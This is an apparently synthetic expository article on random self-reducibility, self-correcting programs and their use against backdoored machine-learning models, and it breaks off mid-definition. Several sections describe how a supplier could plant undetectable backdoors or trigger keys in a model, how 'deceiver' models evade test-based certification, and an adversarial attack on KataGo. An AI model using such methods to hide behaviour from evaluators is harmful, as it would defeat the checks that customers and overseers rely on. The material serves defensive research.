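# Random self-reducibility and AI systems: can a good average score be turned into a guarantee on every input?

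## What a benchmark score says about one chosen input

Some mathematical functions are random self-reducible, which means that anyone who can compute them on most inputs can also compute them on any particular input, by using the answers for randomly chosen inputs. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1980s for cryptography and for repairing faulty programs. More recently, some have asked whether it could also repair machine-learning models, which often score well on average but are wrong on some inputs that nobody can predict.

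### Averages and guarantees

Evaluators usually measure a model with a benchmark, a set of questions with known answers, and count how often the model is right. The target function *f* gives the true answer *f*(*x*) for every possible input *x*, while the model computes a function *M* that agrees with *f* on some inputs and differs on others. An input distribution *D* is a rule for drawing inputs at random. For example, the rule might be to pick any 64-bit string with equal probability, or to pick a tax return at random from last year's pile.

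Average-case accuracy is the probability that a model *M* gives the correct answer *f*(*x*) on an input *x* drawn from a stated distribution *D*, written Pr[*M*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)]. A worst-case guarantee bounds the chance of error on every input, including one chosen by an adversary. A procedure *P* has such a guarantee if, for some small δ, Pr[*P*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)] ≤ δ for every *x*. Here the input is fixed, and the probability comes only from random choices that *P* makes. A model that always returns the same answer to the same input makes no random choices, so its chance of error on each input is either 0 or 1. A single wrong answer therefore rules out a worst-case guarantee for that model, however high its average accuracy.

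György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, describe the contrast in terms of loss, a number that measures how bad an answer is. Standard machine learning minimises the expected loss over a distribution, while what they call exact learning minimises the largest loss over all inputs. The largest loss on any input equals the largest average loss over any distribution, because a distribution can put all its weight on a single input. A worst-case guarantee therefore amounts to a good score on every possible test, which a good score on one or several tests does not imply. György and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers, the type of network behind current language models, answered perfectly on new examples from their training distribution but fell to chance on a different distribution of the same problems.

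Evaluators and most customers can learn about *M* only from its answers. They have black-box access, which means they can submit inputs and read the outputs but can't see the code or the weights (the numbers adjusted during training).

### What a clean test certifies

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, drawn independently from *D*, without a mistake. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of making no mistakes would be (1 − *p*)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003, so the evaluator can state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.3%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the error rate below roughly 3/*n*, with the same confidence, after *n* independent trials with no failures.

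If the inputs are 64-bit strings, all equally likely, there are 2^64 of them, about 1.8 × 10^19, and 0.3% of them is about 5.5 × 10^16. A model with that many wrong answers would still pass the test one time in twenty, and a model with a tenth as many would pass about three times in four, though an adversary needs only one input that the model gets wrong. To lower the bound enough to exclude even a single bad input, the evaluator would have to ask about 3 × 2^64 random questions, three times as many as there are inputs.

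The test still has some value. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated what clean results establish for safety benchmarks, where the "error" is a harmful reply. If a harm would occur once in 100 prompts, the chance of seeing no harmful reply in 299 prompts is below 5%, so AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts, is comfortably large enough to test for it. For rarer harms, a clean run on AdvBench is almost no evidence. It multiplies the odds that the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 by 0.77, where a factor of 1 would mean no evidence. Even a clean run of 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds of one harm rate against another half as large if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

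The arithmetic also assumes that the questions are random draws from the population that matters. NIST's *New Report*, which presents a February 2026 publication by the US standards agency, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often conflate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's fixed questions, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a larger margin of error because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The 0.3% bound applies to generalized accuracy, which is still an average.

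Testing tools with formal proofs have the same limit. *ProCerDCL* (2026) presents a black-box tester for the compilers that translate neural networks into efficient code. Its verdicts have proven error bounds, but each verdict covers only one distribution, which the user specifies. According to the paper, a YES verdict permits rare violations and "implies neither global equivalence nor worst-case robustness". If the user picks a new distribution after looking at earlier results, the tester must draw fresh samples for the bound to hold.

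### The tax office and its supplier

Rare errors need not fall at random, and they are harder to tolerate when they don't. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) give the example of the IRS, the American tax authority, buying a model to screen filings for fraud. A human auditor examines every filing the model flags, and the rest go through without further review. The supplier, a company named Eve, delivers a model that is 90% accurate on filings sampled at random from the US population.

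Eve has also put in a backdoor, hidden behaviour that lets someone else control the model's answers on selected inputs while its average accuracy stays high. The model might use a secret list, always clearing the filings of people Eve favours and, with high probability, sending people she dislikes to audit. Or Eve might build the model so that every filing has some tiny change that would get it cleared. Writing "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street" could be enough. Finding the right change requires a secret key that only Eve holds, so she can sell the service to tax evaders.

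Neither scheme has to change the score noticeably. If Eve favours 1,000 people out of 100 million filers, the list changes the model's accuracy by at most a thousandth of a percentage point. A model with 90% accuracy would give ten million of those filers wrong answers, and its score would be the same whether the errors were accidental or Eve placed them. Many functions have an error rate below any given threshold, and Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor, in general, as a procedure that adversarially selects one of them.

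The IRS can confirm that the average error rate is around some ε with on the order of 1/ε² random labelled filings, a few hundred or a few thousand in practice. It has no comparably efficient test for a promise about every filing. Access to the weights might not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues start from a 2022 result by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, who showed that in some cases an attacker can plant a backdoor that nobody can detect without breaking standard cryptography.

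Weak spots also arise without a malicious supplier. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. Researchers trained an opponent to beat it, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and the opponent won 97% of its games. KataGo's reputation was based on its results against ordinary opponents, while the trained opponent only had to find situations in which KataGo played badly.

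### Why more random questions do not settle it

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) proved in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* that a bigger test can do little to rule out such exceptions. They asked how many questions with known answers an evaluator needs to be certain that a model matches the target function on every input, if the model could be any member of a given class of circuits or networks.

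The proof considers inputs that are strings of *n* bits and groups them by their values on *t* chosen bits, which gives 2^*t* non-overlapping blocks. For each block, the class contains a "deceiver", a function that matches the target everywhere outside the block and is wrong on at least half of the inputs inside it. Each test question lies in exactly one block, so it can expose at most one deceiver. Exposing all of them therefore takes at least 2^*t* questions, which is exponential in *n* if *t* grows in proportion to *n*.

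Deceivers of this sort take few extra components to build. A threshold circuit, whose gates compare a weighted sum with a cutoff, needs only one extra gate. An idealised transformer needs one more attention head (a component that selects which parts of the input to combine) and six more numbers in the internal state at each position. If the evaluator accepts a number of mistakes that grows only polynomially with *n*, the test still needs exponentially many questions. If the evaluator accepts a fixed error rate ε, a manageable number of well-chosen questions is enough, but the model may then be wrong on as many as ε·2^*n* inputs, which is the 0.3% problem again.

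This theorem covers every model in a class, but training might seldom or never produce a deceiver. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis therefore trained transformers to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers is correct, 150 models each for numbers of 8, 10 and 12 bits. The models passed two checks without an error. Each check used up to 20,000 pairs of numbers and tested each pair with the correct sum and with every version of that sum that has one bit flipped. On pairs held back from training, 1 of the 8-bit models still made mistakes, as did 10 of the 10-bit models and 44 of the 12-bit models. The faulty models made few mistakes, with a median of five among the 10-bit ones.

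Most of the models made no errors on the held-out pairs, so training often does produce the right behaviour, at least as far as we can tell from those pairs. But the checks had not separated these models from the faulty ones, and random sampling does so very slowly. No two of the ten faulty 10-bit models erred on the same held-out input, so ten questions would expose them all if we knew where the errors were. With questions drawn at random, a 95% chance of catching all ten would take 3,010,601 questions, about 96% of the held-out pool. These inputs are 31 bits long, and at 64 bits the pool would be too large for anyone to work through.

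Well-targeted questions give far more evidence than additional random ones. Kaur considers a search that would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. For a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000, one failed attempt by this search is as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 clean prompts from a passive benchmark. If a search has the same success rate against both models, its failure is no evidence of safety. An IRS employee who looks for Eve's backdoor without Eve's key is in roughly this position, because the search will almost certainly fail whether or not the backdoor exists.

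### A wrapper around the model

Instead of testing the model further, the IRS could stop relying on its direct answer and use a wrapper. A wrapper is a procedure that takes the filing in question, submits other inputs to the model, and works out an answer from the outputs. Can a wrapper that only calls the model turn a good average score into a guarantee on every input?

A wrapper cannot turn a good average score into a guarantee on every input if the target function is arbitrary. If the true answer at *x* is unrelated to the true answers elsewhere, the model's replies at other inputs carry no information about it, and Eve may have corrupted the reply at *x*. So the wrapper needs a known relation between the target function's value at *x* and its values at other points. Each of the wrapper's queries, taken alone, must also be distributed like a test question, because the score measures the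 model's accuracy only on that distribution. The network itself needs no special structure. Its weights may be impossible to interpret and its supplier may be dishonest, as long as the score is good.

Goldwasser and colleagues say that a good average score can be turned into a guarantee on every input if the task has suitable structure. Their wrappers use random self-reductions, which compute the target function at any input from its values at random inputs. Sceptics say that most tasks have no such structure, and a result by Feigenbaum and Fortnow in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets* supports this view. They proved that the NP-complete problems, a large family that includes many scheduling and routing tasks, have no random self-reduction that fixes all its queries in advance, unless a long-standing conjecture in complexity theory is false. Others would leave the model uncorrected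 and seek a different guarantee, such as a proof with each answer that the user can check, or an estimate of how often the rare failures will occur.

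## How a random self-reduction repairs a program that is usually right

A random self-reduction consists of query functions and a recovery function. The query functions turn the input *x* and some random numbers into new inputs for the program. The recovery function then computes the answer at *x* from the target function's values at those new inputs.

Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Randomized Reductions*, give a precise definition. Let *X* be the set of inputs, and let *r* be a random string, drawn uniformly from some set. Each of the *k* query functions takes *x* and *r* and returns an input, so the queries are *u*₁, …, *u*ₖ. The recovery function *h* must satisfy

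*f*(*x*) = *h*(*x*, *r*, *f*(*u*₁), …, *f*(*u*ₖ))

for every *x* and every *r*. The queries must also have a uniform marginal: whatever *x* is, each query taken alone is equally likely to be any member of *X*. The queries may depend on one another. Neither condition mentions the program, so one reduction serves for every program that is supposed to compute *f*.

### Multiplication by a fixed number

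Take a prime *p* and the function *f*(*x*) = *ax* mod *p*, where *a* is a fixed whole number and "mod *p*" means the remainder after division by *p*. Since *a*(*x* + *r*) − *ar* = *ax*, we have

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*),

with all sums mod *p*. The queries are *x* + *r* and *r*, and the recovery function is a subtraction. If *p* = 101, *a* = 7 and *x* = 20, the right answer is 140 mod 101, or 39. Suppose the random number is 90. The queries are then 9 (which is 110 mod 101) and 90, the correct replies are 63 and 24, and their difference is 39.

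The query *r* is chosen uniformly at random. The query *x* + *r* is also uniform, because adding *x* only shifts the *p* possible values around a circle.

Suppose that a program *P* is right on 90% of inputs, and that an adversary chose which 10% it gets wrong. The self-corrector draws a random *r*, calls *P* on *x* + *r* and on *r*, and subtracts. Each call has a 10% chance of landing on a wrong input, wherever the wrong inputs are. By the union bound, which holds even though the two queries are correlated, the chance that at least one call does so is at most 10% + 10% = 20%. One round is therefore right at least 80% of the time for every *x*, including any *x* that *P* itself gets wrong.

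Repeating the round with fresh random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error much less likely. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the success rate in *N* independent trials falls short of its expected value by *t* or more by exp(−2*Nt*²). The majority can fail only if 50% or fewer of the rounds are correct, compared with the expected 80%, so *t* = 0.3. With 50 rounds, the bound is exp(−9), or about 1.2 × 10^-4. The exact binomial calculation gives about two in a million. The 50 rounds require 100 calls to *P* instead of one.

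The same proof works for any random self-reduction. If *P* has error rate ε and the reduction makes *k* queries, one round fails with probability at most *k*ε. As long as *k*ε is below 1/2, a majority vote over *N* rounds fails with probability at most exp(−2*N*(1/2 − *k*ε)²). For two queries, this means *P* must be right on more than 75% of inputs. The corrector needs many more rounds when accuracy is only just above this threshold. At 76% accuracy, it needs 11,250 rounds to reach the same bound that it reaches in 50 rounds at 90%.

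The proof assumes that the adversary fixes the wrong inputs before the corrector draws *r*, and that the reply to one query does not depend on the other queries. A program that recorded its calls could subtract *r* from *x* + *r* to find *x*, so it could be built to give wrong answers whenever the hidden input was *x*. Each query alone reveals nothing about *x*. Erata and colleagues describe how a weak device can use this to hide its input from two powerful machines that do not communicate, by sending one query to each and combining the replies.

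Nobody really needs a corrector for this function, because dividing one correct answer by its nonzero input, mod *p*, gives *a*. A corrector is more useful for polynomials.

### Polynomials and the permanent

Each input is now a list of *m* numbers from a finite field *F*. A finite field is a finite set in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, such as the remainders modulo a prime. The target function is a polynomial in these *m* numbers. Its degree *d* is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term, counting repeats.

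Trevisan (2004), in *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity*, describes the reduction. The corrector picks a random list *b* and takes the line *x* + *tb*, where *t* runs through the field. Along this line, *f* becomes a polynomial *g*(*t*) = *f*(*x* + *tb*) in one variable, still of degree at most *d*. Since any *d* + 1 values determine such a polynomial, the corrector queries the points with *t* = 1, 2, …, *d* + 1, finds *g* by interpolation, and returns *g*(0), which is *f*(*x*). The field needs at least *d* + 2 elements so that these values of *t* are distinct and nonzero.

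For degree 2 the whole procedure reduces to one formula:

*f*(*x*) = 3*f*(*x* + *b*) − 3*f*(*x* + 2*b*) + *f*(*x* + 3*b*).

For squaring modulo 101, with *x* = 5 and *b* = 10, the queries are 15, 25 and 35, and their squares are 23, 19 and 13. The formula gives 69 − 57 + 13 = 25, which is 5².

Each query is uniform because *t* is not zero. Multiplying a uniformly random *b* by a nonzero *t* only rearranges the possible lists, and adding *x* shifts them. So each query has probability ε of hitting a wrong input, and one round fails with probability at most (*d* + 1)ε. For a majority vote to work, this must be below 1/2, so the error rate must satisfy

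ε < 1/(2(*d* + 1)).

A program with a 95% score meets this condition only up to degree 8. At degree 8, each round makes nine calls and is guaranteed to be right only 55% of the time, so it takes 1,800 rounds, or 16,200 calls, to bring the failure bound down to exp(−9). At degree 9, the bound on a round's failure probability reaches exactly one half, so the vote gives no guarantee.

The most famous example is the permanent of a square matrix. For an *n* × *n* matrix, it is the sum of all products of *n* entries with one entry from each row and one from each column. The determinant has the same terms, but half of them carry minus signs, and those signs make it easy to compute. The permanent belongs to a class of counting problems for which no efficient algorithm is known. It is a polynomial of degree *n* in the *n*² entries, so a 100 × 100 matrix needs 101 queries per round, and the program's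 error rate must be below 1/202, or about 0.5%.

Trevisan points out that if a self-correctable problem is intractable in the worst case, it is also intractable on average. For example, the corrector would turn a fast program with 99.6% accuracy on random 100 × 100 matrices into a fast method for all 100 × 100 matrices. If no fast method for all of them exists, the program can't exist either. So for the hardest self-correctable functions, it may be unrealistic to expect a good average score from a fast program.

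### Tolerating more errors

A single wrong reply among the *d* + 1 usually makes interpolation give the wrong answer. The corrector can tolerate some wrong replies if it queries more points than interpolation needs. In the version that Trevisan explains, it queries 3*d* points on the line and runs the Berlekamp–Welch algorithm, a decoding method for error-correcting codes, which finds the right polynomial whenever fewer than *d* replies are wrong. If the program's error rate is below 1/12, the expected number of wrong replies is below *d*/4. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches four times its average at most a quarter of the time, so the round succeeds with probability at least 3/4.

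The tolerated error rate no longer shrinks as the degree grows. For the 100 × 100 permanent, each round uses 300 queries instead of 101, and the program may be wrong on up to 8.3% of matrices instead of 0.5%. A 95% score is now enough at any degree, as long as the field is large enough to provide the query points.

Goldreich, Rubinfeld and Sudan, in *Learning Polynomials with Queries*, trace how researchers raised the error rate a corrector can tolerate. The earliest correctors tolerated a rate of about 1/*d* for polynomials of degree *d*. A later group raised it to almost 1/4, and Gemmell and Sudan raised it to almost 1/2, in both cases for fields much larger than *d*.

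These two figures depend on how many wrong replies the decoder can correct. With *N* points on a line, and *N* much larger than *d*, it can correct nearly *N*/2. The expected number of wrong replies is ε*N*, so Markov's inequality bounds the chance of reaching *N*/2 by 2ε. This bound is below one half only if ε is below 1/4. Points on a line are too closely related for a better bound of this kind. On a random curve *x* + *tb* + *t*²*c*, however, any two of the queried points are independent. The polynomial along the curve has degree up to 2*d*, which matters little when *N* is large. Independence between pairs keeps the number of wrong replies close to ε*N* almost always, so the decoder can handle any error rate below 1/2.

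If a corrector has only the program and the knowledge that the target is some low-degree polynomial, the program must be right on more than half of the inputs. Otherwise, it could agree with one polynomial on half of the inputs and with a different one on the other half, and no number of calls would determine which is the target. Goldreich and colleagues therefore give an algorithm that returns a list of every degree-*d* polynomial that agrees with the program on at least a fraction δ of inputs, where δ can be as small as a constant times √(*d*/|*F*|) and |*F*| is the size of the field. Choosing the target from this list requires other information about it.

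### Why every query must be uniform over the whole domain

It is easy to write down a corrector that looks right and lacks the uniform marginal. Goldwasser and colleagues introduce self-correction with one, a program *P* that adds and subtracts modulo *n* and is wrong on 15% of its inputs. An input here is a pair of numbers together with the operation. To add *x* and *y*, the corrector draws a random *u* and computes

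*P*(*P*(*x*, +, *u*), +, *P*(*y*, −, *u*)).

The *u* cancels, and the result is *x* + *y* if all three calls are right. The example assumes that the wrong inputs are "chosen independently at random", and the method works under that assumption. The program is then wrong on about 15% of the pairs that begin with *x*, the same share as overall, so all three calls are right about 61% of the time.

The call *P*(*x*, +, *u*) always has *x* in first place, so it is uniform over the *n* pairs that begin with *x* rather than over all *n*² pairs. An adversary can therefore spoil sums involving *x* by corrupting every addition that contains it. For *n* = 1,000 that is 1,999 pairs in a million, so the program is still right on 99.8% of additions. If the corrupted program returns *x* + *u* + 1 in place of *x* + *u*, nearly every round gives *x* + *y* + 1, and more rounds only make the wrong answer more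 certain. The mitigators that Goldwasser and colleagues later construct avoid this weakness because each of their queries has the same distribution as a test input.

The proof doesn't need the queries to be exactly uniform. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) uses a looser condition for comparing problems on random inputs, and it carries over directly. If no input is more than *c* times as likely to be a query as to be a test question, then the probability that a query lands on an input the program gets wrong is at most *c*ε. In the addition example *c* is *n*, since a pair that begins with *x* has probability 1/*n* as a query and 1/*n*² as a test question. With *n* = 1,000 and an error rate of 0.2%, this gives a useless bound of 200%.

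Randomised smoothing, a common defence for image classifiers, fails against a malicious supplier for much the same reason. It queries the model at random points close to *x* and combines the predictions. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker can corrupt the model's predictions throughout the neighbourhood of *x* without noticeably affecting its accuracy.

Nareddy and Mishra (2025), in *Recovery Reductions in the Random Noise Model via Group Theory*, show how much repair depends on where the errors are. They study a table of answers in which the corrupt entries are chosen at random, though an adversary may choose what those entries contain. For satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes it true, they recover the right answer for every formula even when almost half of the table is wrong. Their method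 works because renaming a formula's variables does not change whether it is satisfiable, so the table's answers for the renamed copies provide many votes on the same question. An adversary who could choose which entries to corrupt would corrupt all the copies of one formula. Because satisfiability is NP-complete, the theorem of Feigenbaum and Fortnow makes a comparable repair unlikely against errors placed that way.

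A query can also fall outside the set of inputs on which anyone tested the program, as happens in counting cliques. A *k*-clique is a group of *k* points in a network that are all connected to one another. The number of *k*-cliques is a low-degree polynomial in the entries of a table with a 1 for each connected pair of points and a 0 for each unconnected pair. The line method applies, but its queries are tables filled with arbitrary field elements, which do not describe networks. A program's score on random networks therefore does not measure its accuracy on these queries.

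Boix-Adserà, Brennan and Bresler (2020), in *The Average-Case Complexity of Counting Cliques in Erdős-Rényi Hypergraphs*, showed how to reduce the problem on random tables to the problem on ordinary networks. They write the random table as a sum of 0-1 tables multiplied by powers of two, as in binary, and make each 0-1 table close to a natural random network. Expanding the polynomial then turns one evaluation on the random table into a weighted sum of many evaluations on networks. All of these evaluations must be right, so for dense networks with *n* points the program's error rate has to be below one over a power of log *n*.

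Even linear functions are harder to correct when the inputs must be strings of zeros and ones and the addition is ordinary addition, because *x* + *r* can then contain twos, which makes it an invalid input. In *Local Correction of Linear Functions over the Boolean Cube*, Amireddy, Behera and colleagues (2024) still correct error rates of nearly 1/4, but they need about log *n* queries for inputs of length *n*, instead of two. They also prove that no method can use far fewer queries. Real-valued inputs cause the same difficulty and introduce rounding errors.

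### Testing without an answer key, and the cost rule

All of these correctors require the program's error rate to be below some threshold. A benchmark can establish that it is if correct answers are available. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld, who developed self-correction around 1990, wanted to avoid relying on correct answers, because they usually come from another program, which may contain the same mistake. Their self-tester checks the program's answers against one another.

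*A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes two tests for a program *P* that multiplies two numbers modulo *R*. The linearity test picks random *x*₁, *x*₂ and *y* and checks whether *P*(*x*₁, *y*) + *P*(*x*₂, *y*) equals *P*(*x*₁ + *x*₂, *y*). A program that always returns 0 passes this test every time, and so does one that always returns twice the right answer. So there is also a neighbour test, which checks whether *P*(*z* + 1, *y*) equals *P*(*z*, *y*) + *y*, and both programs fail it.

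The tester rejects a program that fails more than 1 in 144 of the linearity checks or more than 1 in 4 of the neighbour checks. At a 99% confidence level, it makes about 6,900 linearity checks and 192 neighbour checks, which take about 21,000 calls in all. It accepts any program with an error rate of at most 1/864 and rejects any with an error rate of at least 1/16, each with 99% probability. It may accept or reject a program with an error rate in between. Either result is harmless because the matching corrector tolerates an error rate of 1/16.

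That corrector avoids the flaw in the addition example by randomising both inputs. It splits *x* into random parts *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y* into *y*₁ + *y*₂, uses the program to compute the four products of an *x* part and a *y* part, and adds them up. Each of the four pairs is uniformly distributed over all pairs, so if the program's error rate is 1/16, all four calls are right at least 3/4 of the time. Warmbrand's formula gives 12 ln(1/β) rounds for a failure probability of β, which is 111 rounds for one failure in 10,000.

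The linearity test also has a consequence that does not depend on knowing the target. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) contains a version for programs that map strings of bits to a single bit. If the program fails the linearity test with probability at most ε, where ε is at most 1%, then for every input the corrector gets the same answer in at least a 1 − 4ε share of its rounds, apart from small approximation terms. At ε = 1%, that is about 96% of the rounds. The corrected program is therefore consistent on every input, but it may still be wrong, because linearity alone cannot distinguish the target from another linear function. For example, if a program doubles every answer, the corrected program will double every answer too.

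Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld also limit the running time of the tester and corrector. Without a limit, a "corrector" could ignore the program and compute *f* itself, and the user would have to trust the corrector's code instead of the program's. In Warmbrand's account, the limit has two parts. The tester's own work, not counting calls to *P*, must take less time than any correct program for *f* would need, which ensures that the tester isn't simply computing *f*. The total time, including those calls, must stay within a constant factor of *P*'s running time. The same limits apply to the corrector.

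The multiplication corrector meets the rule because it only adds and subtracts, which takes less computation than multiplying. The gap is enormous for the permanent, since interpolating through 101 points takes very little computation compared with finding the permanent of a 100 × 100 matrix. The rule also explains the odd design of the addition example. A corrector that split both numbers would have to add up the pieces afterwards, which is the same task the program is supposed to do. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore have the program do every addition, but this makes the queries non-uniform.

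### From encryption to program repair

The idea began in cryptography. A code that is hard to break in the worst case is of little use if most messages are easy to break, so the designer needs a proof that breaking typical messages is as hard as breaking the hardest ones.

*Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) recounts an early result of this kind by Michael Rabin. Rabin's scheme encrypts a message *m* as *m*² mod *n*, where *n* is the product of two large secret primes. A device that could find a square root for even a fraction 1/log *n* of the encrypted values would let anyone factor *n* by giving it *i*² mod *n* for random choices of *i*. Each square has four roots, and the device has no information about which one was chosen, so half of its successes produce a root other than *i* or −*i*, and such a root reveals a factor of *n*.

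Goldwasser and Micali objected that real messages are not random numbers. If legitimate messages are a vanishingly small fraction of all numbers, a device might decode every one of them and still fail on nearly every random square, so the proof would not apply. This is the mismatch between queries and test distribution again, with the roles reversed. The proof queries the device on random inputs, but the device's success rate is measured on legitimate messages.

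Their own scheme, first presented in 1982, encrypts one bit at a time and relies on the difficulty of telling whether a number is a square modulo *n* when a standard quick test gives no clue. This question has a random self-reduction with a single query. The reduction multiplies *x* by the square of a random number, which leaves the answer unchanged. It then tosses a coin and, on heads, also multiplies by a publicly known non-square, which reverses the answer. The result is uniform over all the numbers the quick test can't settle, whatever *x* was. Someone who could answer correctly for noticeably more than half of these numbers could therefore answer for all of them by repeating this and taking a majority vote.

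Cryptographers use a random self-reduction to argue that the average case of a problem must be hard, because a method for the average case would give a method for every case, and presumably no such method exists. In the late 1980s, Blum and Sampath Kannan, and then Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, used the same reduction to repair a program that works in the average case. Richard Lipton showed that the approach covers every low-degree polynomial over a large enough field, including the permanent. Goldwasser (2002), in *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography*, lists random self-reducibility among the techniques that complexity theory adopted from cryptography.

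Trevisan's survey adds an interpretation in terms of error-correcting codes, which became common in the late 1990s. The values of *f* on all inputs can be written as one enormous string. If *f* is a low-degree polynomial, that string is a codeword of an error-correcting code, and a faulty program's outputs are that codeword with some symbols damaged. A self-corrector is a decoder that recovers one chosen symbol after reading only a few others. Until the recent arrival of automated search, an expert had to find each reduction by hand.

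### Programs that are right on only a small fraction of inputs

A majority vote is useless if the program is right on, for example, 1% of inputs, since two random calls are then both right only about once in 10,000 rounds. A reduction can still use such a program for linear problems. In a linear problem, the task is to compute the product *Mx* for any list *x* of *n* numbers, where *M* is a fixed *n* × *n* matrix over a finite field. The discrete Fourier transform is an example. Direct multiplication takes about *n*² steps, so by the cost rule a reduction has to take fewer.

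In *Improved Quantum Random Self-Reduction for Linear Problems*, Asadi, Hirahara and Shimizu (2026) first show that a reduction cannot work by calling the program alone. Over the field with two elements, a program that always returns zero is right on half of the inputs for every matrix whose rows are all zero except the first. Its replies therefore don't reveal which of these is the target matrix *M*, so the reduction must also be able to look up entries of *M*.

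The reduction relies on the Bogolyubov–Ruzsa lemma from additive combinatorics. Even if the inputs on which the program is right are scattered without any pattern, there is a large subspace *V* (a set of inputs closed under addition and scaling) in which every member can be written in many ways by adding and subtracting a few of these good inputs. The number of good inputs needed is proportional to log(1/ε), where ε is now the fraction of inputs on which the program is right. To find *Mv* for some *v* in *V*, the reduction repeatedly splits *v* into random pieces, runs the program on each piece, and combines the outputs. Most attempts give a wrong answer, but after enough of them one is very likely to be right.

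That leaves a list of candidates for *Mv*, and the reduction chooses among them by comparing two at a time. It finds a position where the two differ, computes the correct entry there from a single row of *M*, and discards any candidate with the wrong entry. This never discards the correct answer, and each comparison takes only about *n* steps.

Most inputs may lie outside *V*, but *V* lacks only about log(1/ε) of the *n* dimensions. The reduction covers the missing dimensions by collecting inputs *g*, outside the space covered so far, for which it has established *Mg*. To find them, it splits an input on which correction has failed into halves with fewer nonzero entries, and splits again where necessary. An input with a single nonzero entry needs only one column of *M*, which the reduction can read directly. Once the collection is complete, every *x* is the sum of a member of *V* and a combination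 of collected inputs.

The slow step is detecting when correction has failed, because an ordinary computer seems to need as long to check a proposed value of *Mx* as to compute it. A quantum computer can check faster. In 2024 Asadi and a different group of co-authors used this to build a reduction for all linear problems that takes about *n*^(3/2) steps plus the program's running time. The new reduction, from September 2026, searches for failures among sparse pieces of the input and takes about *nT*^(1/3) steps, where *T* is the time for one call to the program and lies between *n* and *n*^(3/2). For a fast program, with *T* close to *n*, this is about *n*^(4/3) steps. If *n* is one million, then ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, direct multiplication takes 10^12 steps, the 2024 reduction 10^9 and the new one 10^8. The answer is right with probability at least 2/3 for every *x*,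 and repeating the procedure raises that probability. ChatGPT 5.5 suggested the algorithm and the proof strategy, which the three researchers then checked and simplified.

The method requires a quantum computer that can run the program and look up entries of *M* in superposition, that is, on many inputs at once. Hirahara and Shimizu had already shown that, over small fields, any classical (non-quantum) reduction faster than *n*² must be given some extra information about the matrix and the program. A few bits, on the order of log(1/ε) · log *n*, can be enough.

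The obstacle disappears if the program never gives a wrong answer and returns a "no answer" symbol whenever it cannot give the right one, because failures are then visible without any checking. For a fixed field and a fixed ε, Asadi and colleagues give a classical reduction for such programs that takes little more computation than a single call, up to constant and logarithmic factors, even if the program answers only 1% of inputs.

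## The case for correcting a model through the structure of its task

A self-corrector works no matter which inputs a program gets wrong, even if an enemy chose them. Goldwasser and colleagues use this to propose a defence against dishonest suppliers of machine-learning models. They argue that a customer can remove a backdoor from a model without finding it or knowing whether it exists.

This matters because finding the backdoor may be impossible, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Their work concentrates on relatively simple models, as Quanta Magazine (2023) noted. For other models, researchers have published many attacks and defences, and neither side is clearly ahead.

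Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 proof, compares the alternative to hand washing. Nobody can see the germs, but washing removes any that are there and does no harm if there are none.

### Where the assumptions lie

The defence needs the model to make few errors on average, which the IRS can check with clean filings, meaning randomly sampled filings with correct labels from a source it trusts. The defence also needs the true labels to follow, at least approximately, a function from a structured family, such as the low-degree polynomials. Goldwasser and colleagues count only this second condition as a security assumption, because in general the customer has to take it on trust.

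Eve controls the model but not which filings are fraudulent, so a defence that relies on a property of the labels gives her nothing to tamper with. Randomised smoothing relies instead on a property of the network, which she made. Because Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor so broadly, a defence based on the labels also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

The customer must know something about the task's structure in advance. For some families of functions, such as linear functions, the customer can check this assumption under certain conditions by testing a few random samples. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the repaired model's accuracy might also sometimes confirm it. If the labels lack the assumed structure, the guarantee does not hold.

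### Mitigators and canonical functions

A mitigator is an efficient randomised procedure that can query the suspect model *M* and may also draw clean labelled examples. A global mitigator outputs a complete new model *g*. A local mitigator takes one input *x* and outputs only the answer at *x*, which can take far fewer resources. Either kind must use significantly fewer resources than training from scratch, since otherwise the customer could discard *M* and train a new model on the clean examples.

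One might expect the definition of security to demand a true answer at every input. But real labels are noisy and may not agree fully with any function in the family, so Goldwasser and colleagues demand instead that the output be essentially the same whichever model the supplier delivered. For each population of labelled inputs there must be a canonical distribution, a probability distribution over clean models that depends only on the population and the defender's method. A canonical function is a model drawn from it. A global mitigator is secure if two conditions hold for every model *M* with an error rate of at most ε₀:

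- The total variation distance between the distribution of *g* and the canonical distribution is at most μ(*s*).
- The error rate of *g* is at most ε₁, except with probability at most μ(*s*).

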